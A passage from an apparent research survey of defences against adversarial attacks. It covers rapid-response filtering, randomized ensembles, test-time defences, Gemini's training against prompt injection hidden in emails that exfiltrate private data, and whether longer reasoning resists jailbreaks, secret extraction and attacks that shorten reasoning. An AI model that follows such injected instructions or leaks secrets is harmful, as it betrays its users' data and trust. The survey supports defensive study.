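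The main benefit of updating the network is speed. Training from scratch on the most damaging of the four attacks for each picture gave 37.4 per cent but took 61 hours, whereas each update took about three hours. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-category subset of ImageNet, training from scratch worked better than updating. Even on CIFAR-10, the updated network's final error rate on known attacks was about 65 per cent, so its robustness was still low.

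### Attacks nobody notices

The 2024 paper measures recovery time from when attackers begin using a new attack, while the 2025 paper measures it from when the defender discovers the attack. If an attack works unnoticed for six months and the defender then repairs the model in three hours, the defence could meet a one-day limit under the 2025 definition but not under the 2024 one. The 2024 definition is the relevant one for people harmed during those six months, because it includes that time.

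Missed attacks can also undermine the fast response. Bayoumi and colleagues first designed their defence to protect the model only when a classifier judged a request risky. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73 per cent of all successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and applied the protection to every request. This avoids the need to detect an attack first, but the models refused more harmless requests that were worded to resemble harmful ones. The refusal rate for these requests rose from 9.6 per cent with no defence to 19.6 per cent on one model, and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on the other.

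Operators can find some missed attacks by reviewing answers after sending them, paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, or doing their own search for attacks before any incident. Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to work best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to those of malicious users. They also note that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers. An update comes too late if a single answer can cause great harm.

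### Copies that the developer cannot update

Bans, query matching and filter updates all require control over the running model. A developer who publishes a model's parameters gives up that control over every downloaded copy. The developer cannot see what people ask a copy, ban its users or force an update, and whoever runs a copy can remove its filters. An attacker can also develop an attack on a private copy without triggering an alarm, then try it on a public service that uses the same model.

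Honest operators who run copies of a released model can still protect their own services. Bayoumi and colleagues' defence works on models as released and needs no training. But each operator has to install and update it, so an attack that one service has blocked may still work on others. The defence doesn't help when the person running the copy wants the harmful answer.

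## Does it help to keep changing the model before attacks arrive?

Continuous adjustment changes the model or its processing as a precaution, so it does not depend on anyone noticing an attack. It can stop an attacker from reusing a known mistake, but in most tests it has not made new mistakes much harder to find. Developers have made clearer progress by attacking their own model and retraining it on the results, though the gains vary greatly between kinds of attack.

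### One mistake, repeated

Goodfellow's case for changing models rests on the attacker described earlier, who tries ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong and then keeps sending that one. If the model's ordinary error rate is r and the attacker can send m inputs, the share of wrong answers is about

(m − 1/r) / m

because the search takes 1/r tries on average and every later input is an error. With an error rate of 2 per cent and 10,000 inputs, this comes to 99.5 per cent. Keeping it down to 5 per cent would take an error rate of about one in 10,000, and the attacker could still raise it by sending more inputs. Adversarial training makes this attack slightly easier, because it usually increases the error rate on ordinary pictures.

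The danger depends on how much an attacker risks by failing. Someone who wears patterned glasses to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance risks arrest at the first failure. But an attacker passing off a fake image as genuine can upload many candidates to a detector from anonymous accounts and needs only one to pass.

Randomizing the model's answers, with fixed probabilities for each input, helps only a little. If the correct answer to some input is not the model's most probable answer, the model gets that input wrong at least half the time. An attacker can search for such an input and keep sending it.

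Goodfellow's alternative is a model that changes after every input. It memorises each one and abstains if it sees the same input again, so an attacker can exploit each mistake only once. In the example above, an attacker who keeps looking for new mistakes succeeds about 200 times in 10,000 instead of about 9,950.

However, the memory doesn't correct any of the model's mistakes, and an attacker with a private copy of the model can collect them in advance. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the model gets 10,000 of about 500,000 ordinary pictures wrong, and an attacker who sends each of these once gets only wrong answers. A small change to a picture also avoids a match, as with an exact response table. Honest users lose out too, because if two people receive the same email and both ask whether it is spam, the second gets no answer. Goodfellow offers the memorising model as an illustration and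 calls it impractical.

A practical version would need updates so unpredictable that an attacker's copy of the model soon goes out of date. These updates would help only if they changed which inputs the model gets wrong. If the model changes every day and each mistake has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an update, a mistake found today will work for ten days on average. Many mistakes may survive, since many images altered to fool one network also fool others. The updates also cannot move the boundary between two classes far without causing errors on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow therefore suggests abstaining near the boundary and limiting how many queries each user can make, so that attackers don't find mistakes faster than updates remove them.

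### The case for choosing at random

A simpler way to vary a model is to keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each input. Pinot and colleagues proved that, if attackers incur a penalty for each change, then for any single classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers has a lower worst-case risk. The defender builds the mixture by finding the best attack on the original classifier and adding the classifier that performs best against that attack. An efficient attack on one of the two then tends to fail on the other.

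They illustrate this with a small set of points, eight of which an attacker can push across the classifier's boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which blocks five attacks but opens up four new ones, leaving seven. The random mixture instead uses the old boundary half the time and an altered one the other half. Two of the original attacks still always work, six work half the time, and three new ones also work half the time:

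2 + 6 × ½ + 3 × ½ = 6.5

Both defences move some weaknesses to new places. The mixture comes out ahead because most of its weaknesses are unreliable.

Pinot and colleagues built a mixture by training one network adversarially, then training a second in the ordinary way on pictures altered to fool the first. The system used the first network for 80 per cent of inputs. On CIFAR-10, at the usual limit of 8/255, they reported 55 per cent robust accuracy for the mixture and 42 per cent for the adversarially trained network alone. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 83 to 80 per cent.

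### A stronger attack on the mixture

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) found that this gain came from a weak test. Pinot and colleagues' attack followed the gradient of the average loss across the two networks. This method can miss attacks that work, even though it seems right for an attacker who doesn't know which network will answer.

Suppose an input consists of two numbers and the attacker can move it a distance of 1 in any direction. One classifier fails if the first number rises by at least 0.8, and the other fails if the second number does. The average of their gradients points diagonally, so the attacker raises both numbers by about 0.71 and fools neither classifier. Raising only the first number by 1 would have fooled the first classifier, and therefore the mixture half the time.

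Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack takes the classifiers one at a time. It finds a change that would fool the current one, combines it with the changes so far, and keeps the result unless it makes the mixture more accurate. For one network design on CIFAR-10, the mixture's robust accuracy was 61.1 per cent under the older attack and 40.7 per cent under the new one. The adversarially trained network alone reached 45.7 per cent, so adding the second network made the system weaker. The same happened with all five network designs and all four image collections that Dbouk and Shanbhag tried.

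This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes an ideal second classifier and a penalty on the attacker for each change. A network trained on attacked pictures only roughly approximates that classifier.

The researchers also tested a mixture of three networks trained to have different weaknesses. This resembles what computer-security engineers call a moving-target defence, in which a system keeps changing so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Each network classified about 87 per cent of pictures correctly when the attack targeted one of the others, but failed completely against attacks on itself. Attacking only one network would therefore leave the mixture with an average accuracy of about 58 per cent. The new attack reduced it to 14.9 per cent. An average this far below 33 per cent is possible only if, for many pictures, a single change fools all three networks, so their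 weaknesses overlapped much more than the first test suggested.

### Randomness and persistence

Randomness can also help an attacker directly, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out. Suppose a random defence classifies a particular altered picture correctly with probability p each time. An attacker who sends the picture N times fails only if every answer is correct, which has probability

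p^N

With p = 0.99 and N = 100, the chance that every answer is correct is 37 per cent, so the attacker will probably get at least one error. If the defender instead draws the random numbers once and reuses them for every input, the picture still has a 99 per cent chance of being classified correctly, but sending it again gives the same answer. In tests on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of randomised smoothing fell as the attacker repeated each picture, but stayed the same when the noise was fixed.

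This differs from Goodfellow's argument because the two consider attackers with different goals. Lucas and colleagues' attacker needs one error on one particular input, for example to get a malicious file past a scanner. Goodfellow's attacker wants as many errors as possible, on any inputs. If the noise is fixed, an attacker with many pictures like the one above will find a misclassified one after about 100 tries and can then reuse it indefinitely. If the noise is fresh each time, every reuse has only a 1 per cent chance of working. Fresh noise therefore spreads the same errors over more inputs, which is worse for the defender when the attacker needs only one success and better when the attacker needs a reliable method.

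Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness makes individual attacks harder to find. They gave an attacker full knowledge of three random defences and of versions of them with fixed noise. For randomised smoothing, the difference between random and fixed noise disappeared once each answer averaged about five noisy copies. For a defence that adds noise to a picture and removes it with an image generator, robust accuracy was 88 per cent with random noise, 83 per cent when the system alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67 per cent with a single pattern. They conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise. Part of the remaining gap may arise because changing noise also disrupts the search for an attack, which makes the test weaker.

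*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect that a classifier with fixed noise can be nearly as robust as a random one. Its method draws several sets of random numbers in advance and takes a majority vote over the answers they produce. The number of sets needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker. But once the sets are fixed, the system no longer changes, so an attacker can again reuse any mistake.

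### Networks that correct themselves

Other defences adjust each input, or the network's internal values, before giving an answer. *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) takes the idea from chip design, where sensors on a chip measure its performance and a control circuit compensates for faults. The method assumes that natural pictures lie close to a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pictures, and that attacks push pictures off it. It makes the same assumption about the values that each layer computes.

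Before deployment, the researchers train an autoencoder for each layer on unaltered pictures. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The difference between a layer's values and their reconstruction indicates how far those values are from the surface. For each new picture, the system chooses a correction uₜ to add to the values xₜ at each layer t, so as to minimise

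the sum over all layers of [ ½ × (distance of xₜ + uₜ from the surface)² + ½ × c × (length of uₜ)² ]

The number c, set to 0.001, discourages large corrections. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start with the correction that would move each layer's values to their reconstruction.
2. Run the picture through the network with the corrections in place.
3. Work backwards from the last layer, calculating how each correction affects the total, including its effect on later layers, and improve it in ten small steps.
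4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for three rounds, then use the network's answer.

In the simplified case of a flat surface, a correction multiplies the part of the attacker's change that points away from the surface by c/(1 + c), or about 0.001, and leaves the part along the surface untouched. If a change of length 1 consists of 0.8 away from the surface and 0.6 along it, almost exactly 0.6 remains. The correction can still make attacks much harder. For a linear classifier with a randomly placed boundary, if natural pictures fill only 31 of 3,072 dimensions, the attacker needs a change about ten times larger. But the weaknesses along the surface are still there, and an attacker who knows about the correction can aim for them.

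An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified no pictures correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. The corrections raised its accuracy under attack to 63.9 per cent and lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures only from 94.7 to 92.8 per cent. They also improved an adversarially trained network, from 82.4 to 87.5 per cent on unaltered pictures and from 48.7 to 66.6 per cent under attack. In these tests, the attacker knew the network but not the correction method. The results also depended on how well the autoencoders matched the data. With less suitable autoencoders, the ordinary network's accuracy was 83.0 per cent on unaltered pictures and 40.3 per cent under attack.

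The corrections differ from picture to picture, but the same picture always gets the same corrections and the same answer. In Goodfellow's terms, this is still a fixed model, so an attacker who finds a picture that causes a mistake can use it again.

### Nine defences retested

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine defences that adjust the input or the network for each picture, including an earlier version of the self-healing network. Its developers had claimed 50 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against small perturbations of up to 2/255. Croce and colleagues trained their own copy, which reached 34.5 per cent when the attack targeted only the underlying network, but 5.6 per cent when the attack's gradients took the corrections into account. The earlier version used flat surfaces instead of autoencoders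 in this test, so the result doesn't settle how the later version would do against the same kind of attack.

The figures below are for CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 unless the table gives another. The last column compares the time per image with and without the defence on the same network.

| What the defence does | Claimed robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy | Same network without the defence | Time per picture |
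|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws internal values towards stable points | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the values at each layer (limit 2/255) | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Alters the picture to weaken the classifier's first answer | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alters the picture to strengthen the classifier's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Alters the picture until modified copies get similar scores | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
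| Alters the picture in one step, using a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Alters the picture to make an attack detector less suspicious | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Alters the picture using comparisons with other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Four of the defences made a robust network weaker. The largest improvement came from adding and removing noise, which raised an undefended network's accuracy under attack from 0 to 33.7 per cent. Adversarial training achieves much higher accuracy without any extra computation per picture classified.

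The defence that strengthens the classifier's first answer cannot correct a mistake, because making a classifier more confident in its answer doesn't change that answer. The network appeared more robust when tested with attacks that rely on the classifier's confidence scores, because the defence disrupted those attacks. This result was misleading, since an attack that used only the final labels succeeded equally often with and without the defence.

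Some developers also misused AutoAttack by running it on the underlying network and then testing the defended network on the resulting pictures. When AutoAttack fails on a picture, it returns the original, so many of the test pictures were unaltered. For the defence in the first row, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9 per cent accuracy with this procedure and 52.2 per cent when every picture was altered.

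A more recent defence has kept part of its benefit under an adaptive attack. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift the picture by a few pixels in every direction and run the network on each shifted copy. They then realign the resulting internal features and average them. The attacker's changes tend to affect each copy differently and partly cancel out, while the features of the real object reinforce each other.

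This raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under 100-step PGD from 46.4 to 55.2 per cent. When the attacker knew every shift and used gradients from all the copies, robust accuracy was 52.4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, falling from 85.0 to 84.9 per cent. The six-point gain against the informed attacker is modest but more credible than most of the claims in the table, although the adaptive tests did not include AutoAttack. Lao and colleagues also argue that an adaptive attack needs too much memory for standard hardware, at 10.6 gigabytes for one larger picture. But an attacker can reduce the memory needed by processing the shifted copies one at a time.

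### Attacking and retraining Gemini

Developers can also attack a model in-house and retrain it before outsiders find its weaknesses. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this for its Gemini language models. In the main tests, Gemini acts as an assistant that can read a user's email and calendar. An attacker hides instructions in a message, and the attack succeeds if Gemini sends the attacker private information, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the private details or the earlier conversation, so the same hidden text has to work in many situations.

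Google DeepMind runs automated attacks continuously against old, current and forthcoming versions of Gemini. For Gemini 2.5, the developers used the results in training as follows:

1. They generated a wide range of simulated conversations, with different tools, requests and invented private details.
2. They ran several automated attacks and used the successful injections to generate thousands more.
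3. For each successful injection they produced a safe answer, by adding a warning to the prompt and keeping only answers that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.
4. They trained the model on these answers, and also used reinforcement learning, which does not need answers written in advance.
5. They attacked the new model afresh.

The table compares attack success rates for Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5, both tested without the deployed product's other safeguards. The training included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool.

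| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking strings) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89 to 42 per cent. Random-looking strings almost stopped working, even through the tool left out of training, so the model had learned something more general than a list of known attacks. But the best attack in ordinary language still worked nearly every time through the calendar. Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater ability probably made the ordinary-language attacks more effective, since models that follow instructions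 better can be easier to divert.

Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested with old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92 per cent on that model to 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had used only these attacks. Similarly, after nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo resisted the attackers it had trained against but lost to new ones.

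New attacks on Gemini 2.5 also took little effort to develop. TAP needed 2,160 queries to produce its best injection for each tool, fewer than the 2,700 and 4,320 it had needed against Gemini 2.0. A program can send that many queries long before developers can train and release another version. The model stays fixed between releases, so an injection that works once can work against many users.

The developers report that security training caused no noticeable loss of performance in ordinary use. They cite one version of Gemini 2.5 that scored 1,392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, level with other leading models. This suggests that any loss was small, but measuring it directly would require an otherwise identical model without the security training.

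In the hardest test, TAP through the calendar, adding the warning to the prompt at the time of use made a larger difference than training. The attack's success rate was 94.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 without the warning, 10.8 per cent against Gemini 2.0 with it, and 6.2 per cent against Gemini 2.5 with it. But the warning is an instruction not to reveal private information, so it interferes when a user wants to send such details to someone they trust.

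Shi and colleagues do not expect repeated attack and retraining to make a model immune. They think listing every possible attack is intractable, and they expect attackers to keep succeeding with new techniques or greater effort. They aim to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect, with further protections in the application around the model and in the hardware it runs on.

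## Does extra computation on each input make a model harder to fool?

Developers can also leave a model's parameters unchanged and have it do more computation on each input. The image defences that Croce and colleagues retested did this and gained little. Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, have done better. Longer reasoning makes them much harder to fool when they have a clear rule to apply and can read the input correctly. It helps less when the rule is vague, and it can create new weaknesses when attackers can see the reasoning or when the model can act while it reasons.

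### Fixed and active defences

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) studied this question mathematically in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, and extended their results in a version from October 2026. They compare two kinds of defence in which the defender trains a model and publishes it with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. The attacker studies the model and the rule, then sends a batch of inputs of any kind. In a fixed defence, the defender answers with the published model, while in an active defence, the defender may do more computation after seeing the batch and answers with the result. Either defence succeeds if the defender answers most of the batch correctly or flags inputs in the batch at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs.

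For classification, where each input has exactly one correct label, the stronger side's advantage decides the matter once it is quadratic. Suppose the stronger side can use about S computing steps and the weaker side well under √S, for instance a trillion steps against well under a million. For every task that a learner can master within √S/(4 log S) steps, which is several thousand in this example, at least one of these exists:

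- a single attack that fools every weaker defender
- a single fixed defence that withstands every weaker attacker.

The proof treats the contest as a game in which both sides may choose their programs at random. The defender scores points for correct answers and for distinguishing the attacker's inputs from ordinary ones. Such a game has a value, and each side can come close to its best result by choosing at random among only a few programs, so this mixture can run within S steps. If the value is low, the attacker's mixture is the attack that fools every defender.

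If the value is high, the defender publishes an ordinary classifier and uses the winning mixture to check it. To decide whether to flag an input, the defender secretly tosses a coin, then either repeats the mixture's own flag or flags the input if the mixture and the classifier give different labels. A disagreement means at least one of them is wrong, because only one label can be correct.

The guarantees are modest. With one choice of settings, the attack makes every weaker defender get at least 10 per cent of its inputs wrong and shifts the flag rate by at most one percentage point. The alternative is a defence that gets at most 25 per cent wrong, unless the flag rate shifts by at least 0.005 percentage points. Detecting a shift that small could take millions of inputs.

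### A task that defeats every fixed model

The proof doesn't work for generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers, so a disagreement doesn't imply a mistake. Gluch and colleagues constructed a generative task on which an active defence succeeds and every fixed defence with the same training budget fails.

Each question in this task gives a position in a long computation that has to run one step at a time, along with a proof that the position is correct. A question at level ℓ gives the position after ℓ steps. A valid answer is a correct position at least √ℓ steps later, so a question at level 10,000 needs an answer at level 10,100 or higher. Ordinary questions have very low levels, so a model can answer them all by storing one position from far ahead.

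Every valid answer is also a harder question, which gives the attacker a method:

1. The attacker puts an easy question to the published model, then submits the answer as the next question, and so on.
2. With a training budget of S steps, the model cannot know positions much beyond level S. The chain gets there after about 2√S rounds, or 2,000 rounds if S is a million, and the model gives an invalid answer.
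3. The attacker encrypts the question that caused the failure. Half of all ordinary questions are encrypted too, so the defender cannot see that this one has an unusually high level and cannot flag it.

An active defence continues the computation from the position given in the question. An attacker limited to about S steps cannot produce a question much above level S, so about √S further steps, multiplied by a factor for the cryptography, are enough. The encryption lets the defender take these steps without decrypting the question.

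The proof needs several cryptographic tools, whose security researchers assume but have not proved:

- encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, with separate keys for different identities (identity-based fully homomorphic encryption)
- computations that extra processors cannot speed up much (non-parallelising languages)
- proofs of correctness that a program can extend one step at a time (incrementally verifiable computation).

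In a second version of the task, training examples are the scarce resource. The active defence succeeds by drawing about √K new examples after an attack, where K is the number used in training. This version replaces the last two tools with digital signatures and short proofs that reveal only the fact they prove.

The fixed model loses because the theorem allows it far fewer than √S steps per answer. If it could run for longer, the developer could publish the active procedure. The result therefore compares little computation per input with a lot, and it does not require the parameters to change. For classification, the same separation is impossible because a defender can move the extra computation into the flagging rule.

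The task is also very different from what people ask language models to do. Its questions include certificates of work already done, and the active defence ignores the trained model and continues the calculation itself. Gluch and colleagues acknowledge that this is a separate computation, not a model reasoning for longer. They leave open whether any task requires the defender to build on what the model learned. The theorem proves that extra computation can be necessary, but experiments are needed to find out whether it helps real models.

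### Giving a reasoning model more time

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini with different amounts of reasoning. They did no adversarial training for these tests. In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus 1.

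One attack filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a second language model that revised its text after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. A white-box attack used gradients to adjust the numbers that represent the text inside the model. At any fixed level of attacker effort, the first attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases it rose at first, probably because a model with very little reasoning could not carry out the attacker's instructions either.

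More reasoning also helped against the white-box attack in nearly all tasks, although an attacker with enough unrestricted control still succeeded almost every time. When the researchers hid instructions in web pages, longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level and tried them on the other levels.

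| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest, but the attacker needed about the same number of attempts against each of the three middle levels. Even the highest level only doubled the attacker's work.

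An attacker who reworded harmful requests until their intent was no longer obvious succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's own policies, since much of the information also has legitimate uses. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but cannot settle what an ambiguous law should say.

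Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. One attack made o1-mini reason less than usual, which made it easier to fool, while o1-preview was more resistant. Higher reasoning levels helped on average, but at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5 per cent of inputs with the most reasoning than on typical ones, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

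### Does reasoning improve judgements about harm?

Other experiments confirm that harmful requests are a harder case. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared four open models with reasoning switched on and off. Between 70 and 97 per cent of prompts were either refused in both modes or answered in both. With reasoning on, no model improved both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones.

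The researchers also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted the final verdict with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 per cent (the average of its accuracies on refusals and on compliances). After the first fifth of the reasoning, the verdict rarely changed, even when the text read like a weighing of the arguments for and against.

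In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning helped more when the harm was not obvious. They tested 15 models on harmful requests that were either stated outright or had to be pieced together from a long text. In the longest texts, the models responded safely to 95 per cent of the explicit requests and 40 to 45 per cent of the implied ones. More reasoning effort made the models refuse implied requests more often, but they still gave some unsafe answers.

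These results are compatible if the model can judge an explicit request before it starts reasoning but recognises an implied one only while reasoning. What the model reasons about also matters. *RAPO* (2026) found that as jailbreaks became more complex, a smaller share of the models' reasoning was about safety and the attacks succeeded more often.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested models used only to detect attacks. Every model detected them better with reasoning switched off, though the experiment allowed only a small amount of reasoning.

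### When attackers can see the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters against injected instructions, attempts to extract secrets from the prompt, and harmful requests. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit, or by prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 75 per cent of injected instructions, up from 35 per cent, and withheld the secret in about 80 per cent of extraction attempts, up from 60 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

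Those figures count only the final answer. If an attacker can read the reasoning, every extra token is another chance to reveal something. Suppose each token has a probability p of giving away the secret. After L tokens, the chance that it has appeared is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If the risk p at each token is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 per cent after 100 tokens and 80 per cent after 16,000. In real reasoning the risk varies between tokens, but measured robustness also fell as reasoning got longer. When the researchers looked for leaked secrets in the reasoning of another model, R1-Qwen-14B, its robustness fell by roughly 60 per cent between the shortest and longest reasoning limits.

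The harm from what a model writes in its reasoning depends on the attack. A model can safely mention an injected instruction if it then ignores it, but a secret or a dangerous recipe causes harm as soon as the attacker reads it.

Hiding the reasoning removes most, but not all, of this risk. In one contest, participants extracted the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models can also use outside tools while they reason, so an injected instruction can take effect before the final answer. In a simulation of such tool use, Phi-4-reasoning avoided every unsafe action with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87 per cent of them with 8,000 tokens. This evidence is preliminary because the models had no real tools.

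### Reasoning about a misread picture

Longer reasoning has helped much less against altered images. A version of o1 that accepts pictures misclassified 46 per cent of a set of attacked photographs, and 39 per cent with the most reasoning tested. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model can benefit from extra computation only if training has prepared it for inputs like the attacked ones. In one of their examples, a model without adversarial training described an attacked picture of a bird as a person swimming. A second model then reasoned about this description, which lacked the information it needed.

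The researchers compared three similar models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each model classified 200 photographs, either immediately or after writing up to 500 tokens.

| Adversarial training | Ordinary pictures, immediate answer | Ordinary pictures, with reasoning | Attacked pictures, immediate answer | Attacked pictures, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
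| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The two adversarially trained models gained about as much on attacked pictures as on ordinary ones, while the model without adversarial training gained only about half as much. This suggests that adversarial training let the usual benefits of reasoning carry over to attacked pictures. This table alone is limited evidence, because the first two models' gains on attacked pictures differ by only six pictures.

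The difference was clearer in a white-box experiment. The researchers added an instruction to trust a text description over the picture, and repeated the description up to five times, which made the model process more text without any reasoning. The average number of steps an attacker needed rose from 25 to 63 for the extensively trained model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained one. In both cases, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64/255, which is much more than usual. With smaller changes, the lightly trained model also benefited, and the attacker needed 27 steps instead of 19.

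The same pattern appeared in a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. Using thousands of reasoning tokens per image made the model significantly more robust only after the researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images.

### What thirty tokens can buy

Some developers have instead removed the reasoning to save time. Decision models choose directly from a list of actions, such as clicking a particular button on a web page. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models on 1,440 simple calculations in November 2026. An attacker could add a comment to the page, either stating a false result or reinterpreting the figures. The models averaged 91.0 per cent accuracy on clean pages, but in 81.2 per cent of cases at least one of the two comments led to the attacker's chosen answer.

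The researchers then used 48 of the tasks to compare OpenAI's Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a general model built on the same base. In the prompt, both models were instructed to treat outside comments with caution.

| System | Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy, clean pages | Accuracy, pages with false comments | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | Not reported | 77.1% | 38.5% | 0.29 s |
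| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 0 | 87.5% | 68.8% | 1.19 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, low effort | 28 | 100% | 95.8% | 1.94 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium effort | 36 | 100% | 97.9% | 1.96 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, high effort | 39 | 100% | 99.0% | 1.87 s |

Reasoning accounts for only part of the rise from 38.5 to 95.8 per cent that Li and colleagues emphasise. Switching to the general model without reasoning added 30 points and 0.9 seconds. Low-effort reasoning added another 27 points and about 0.75 seconds, a large gain for 28 tokens. However, the tasks favour reasoning because the page always contained the figures needed to check the comment, and the attacker did not adapt to the model that reasoned.

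Extra computation may not help as much in latent reasoning models, which do their intermediate work in lists of numbers instead of text. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), all eight such models lost at least 80 per cent of their accuracy under attack.

### Fixed parameters, variable effort

Longer reasoning does not require changing a model's parameters, so developers can combine it with training-time defences. They can train and freeze a model, and decide in advance how much computation it should use on different inputs. The model may then be safer than it would be with a short, uniform limit on computation. The image experiments suggest that this procedure supplements adversarial training but cannot replace it.

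Long reasoning on every input would be expensive. If a system used 16,000 tokens for one input in a hundred and 100 tokens for the rest, the average would be

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 16,000 = 259 tokens

This takes only 2.6 times as much computation as short reasoning on every input, instead of 160 times. But the system has to recognise which inputs need the extra reasoning, and an attacker will try to make a dangerous input look easy.

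A model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether its decision is correct. One of the decision models, Jev 1.13, was at least 80 per cent confident in 1,251 of its 1,440 decisions on clean pages, and only 0.7 per cent of these were wrong. On pages with a false result, it was at least 80 per cent confident in 924 decisions, and 75 per cent of these were wrong. A system that sent only decisions below 80 per cent confidence to a slower model would have accepted all of these errors.

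Zaremba and colleagues propose using more reasoning when the stakes are high. For example, a developer could require it before every payment or outgoing email, so that the wording of a web page would not determine how carefully the model checks the action. They also suggest monitoring for unusually short reasoning, which would reveal some attempts to make the model reason less.

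## How do the approaches compare in robustness, cost and coverage?

Training protects every copy of a model but takes a long time to redo. Tables and detectors are quicker to fix, but they work only while the operator controls the system. The figures in the table below come from different models and threat models, so they are rough indications of size and not a basis for ranking the approaches.

| Measure | Fixed model | Response table | Detect-then-respond | Continuous adjustment |
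|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Good for narrow types: about 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Near-complete for exact repeats, often good for variants | Good: one retrained filter cut the success of similar attacks by over 99% | Mixed: retraining nearly stopped some attacks on Gemini, but most per-picture adjustments added little |
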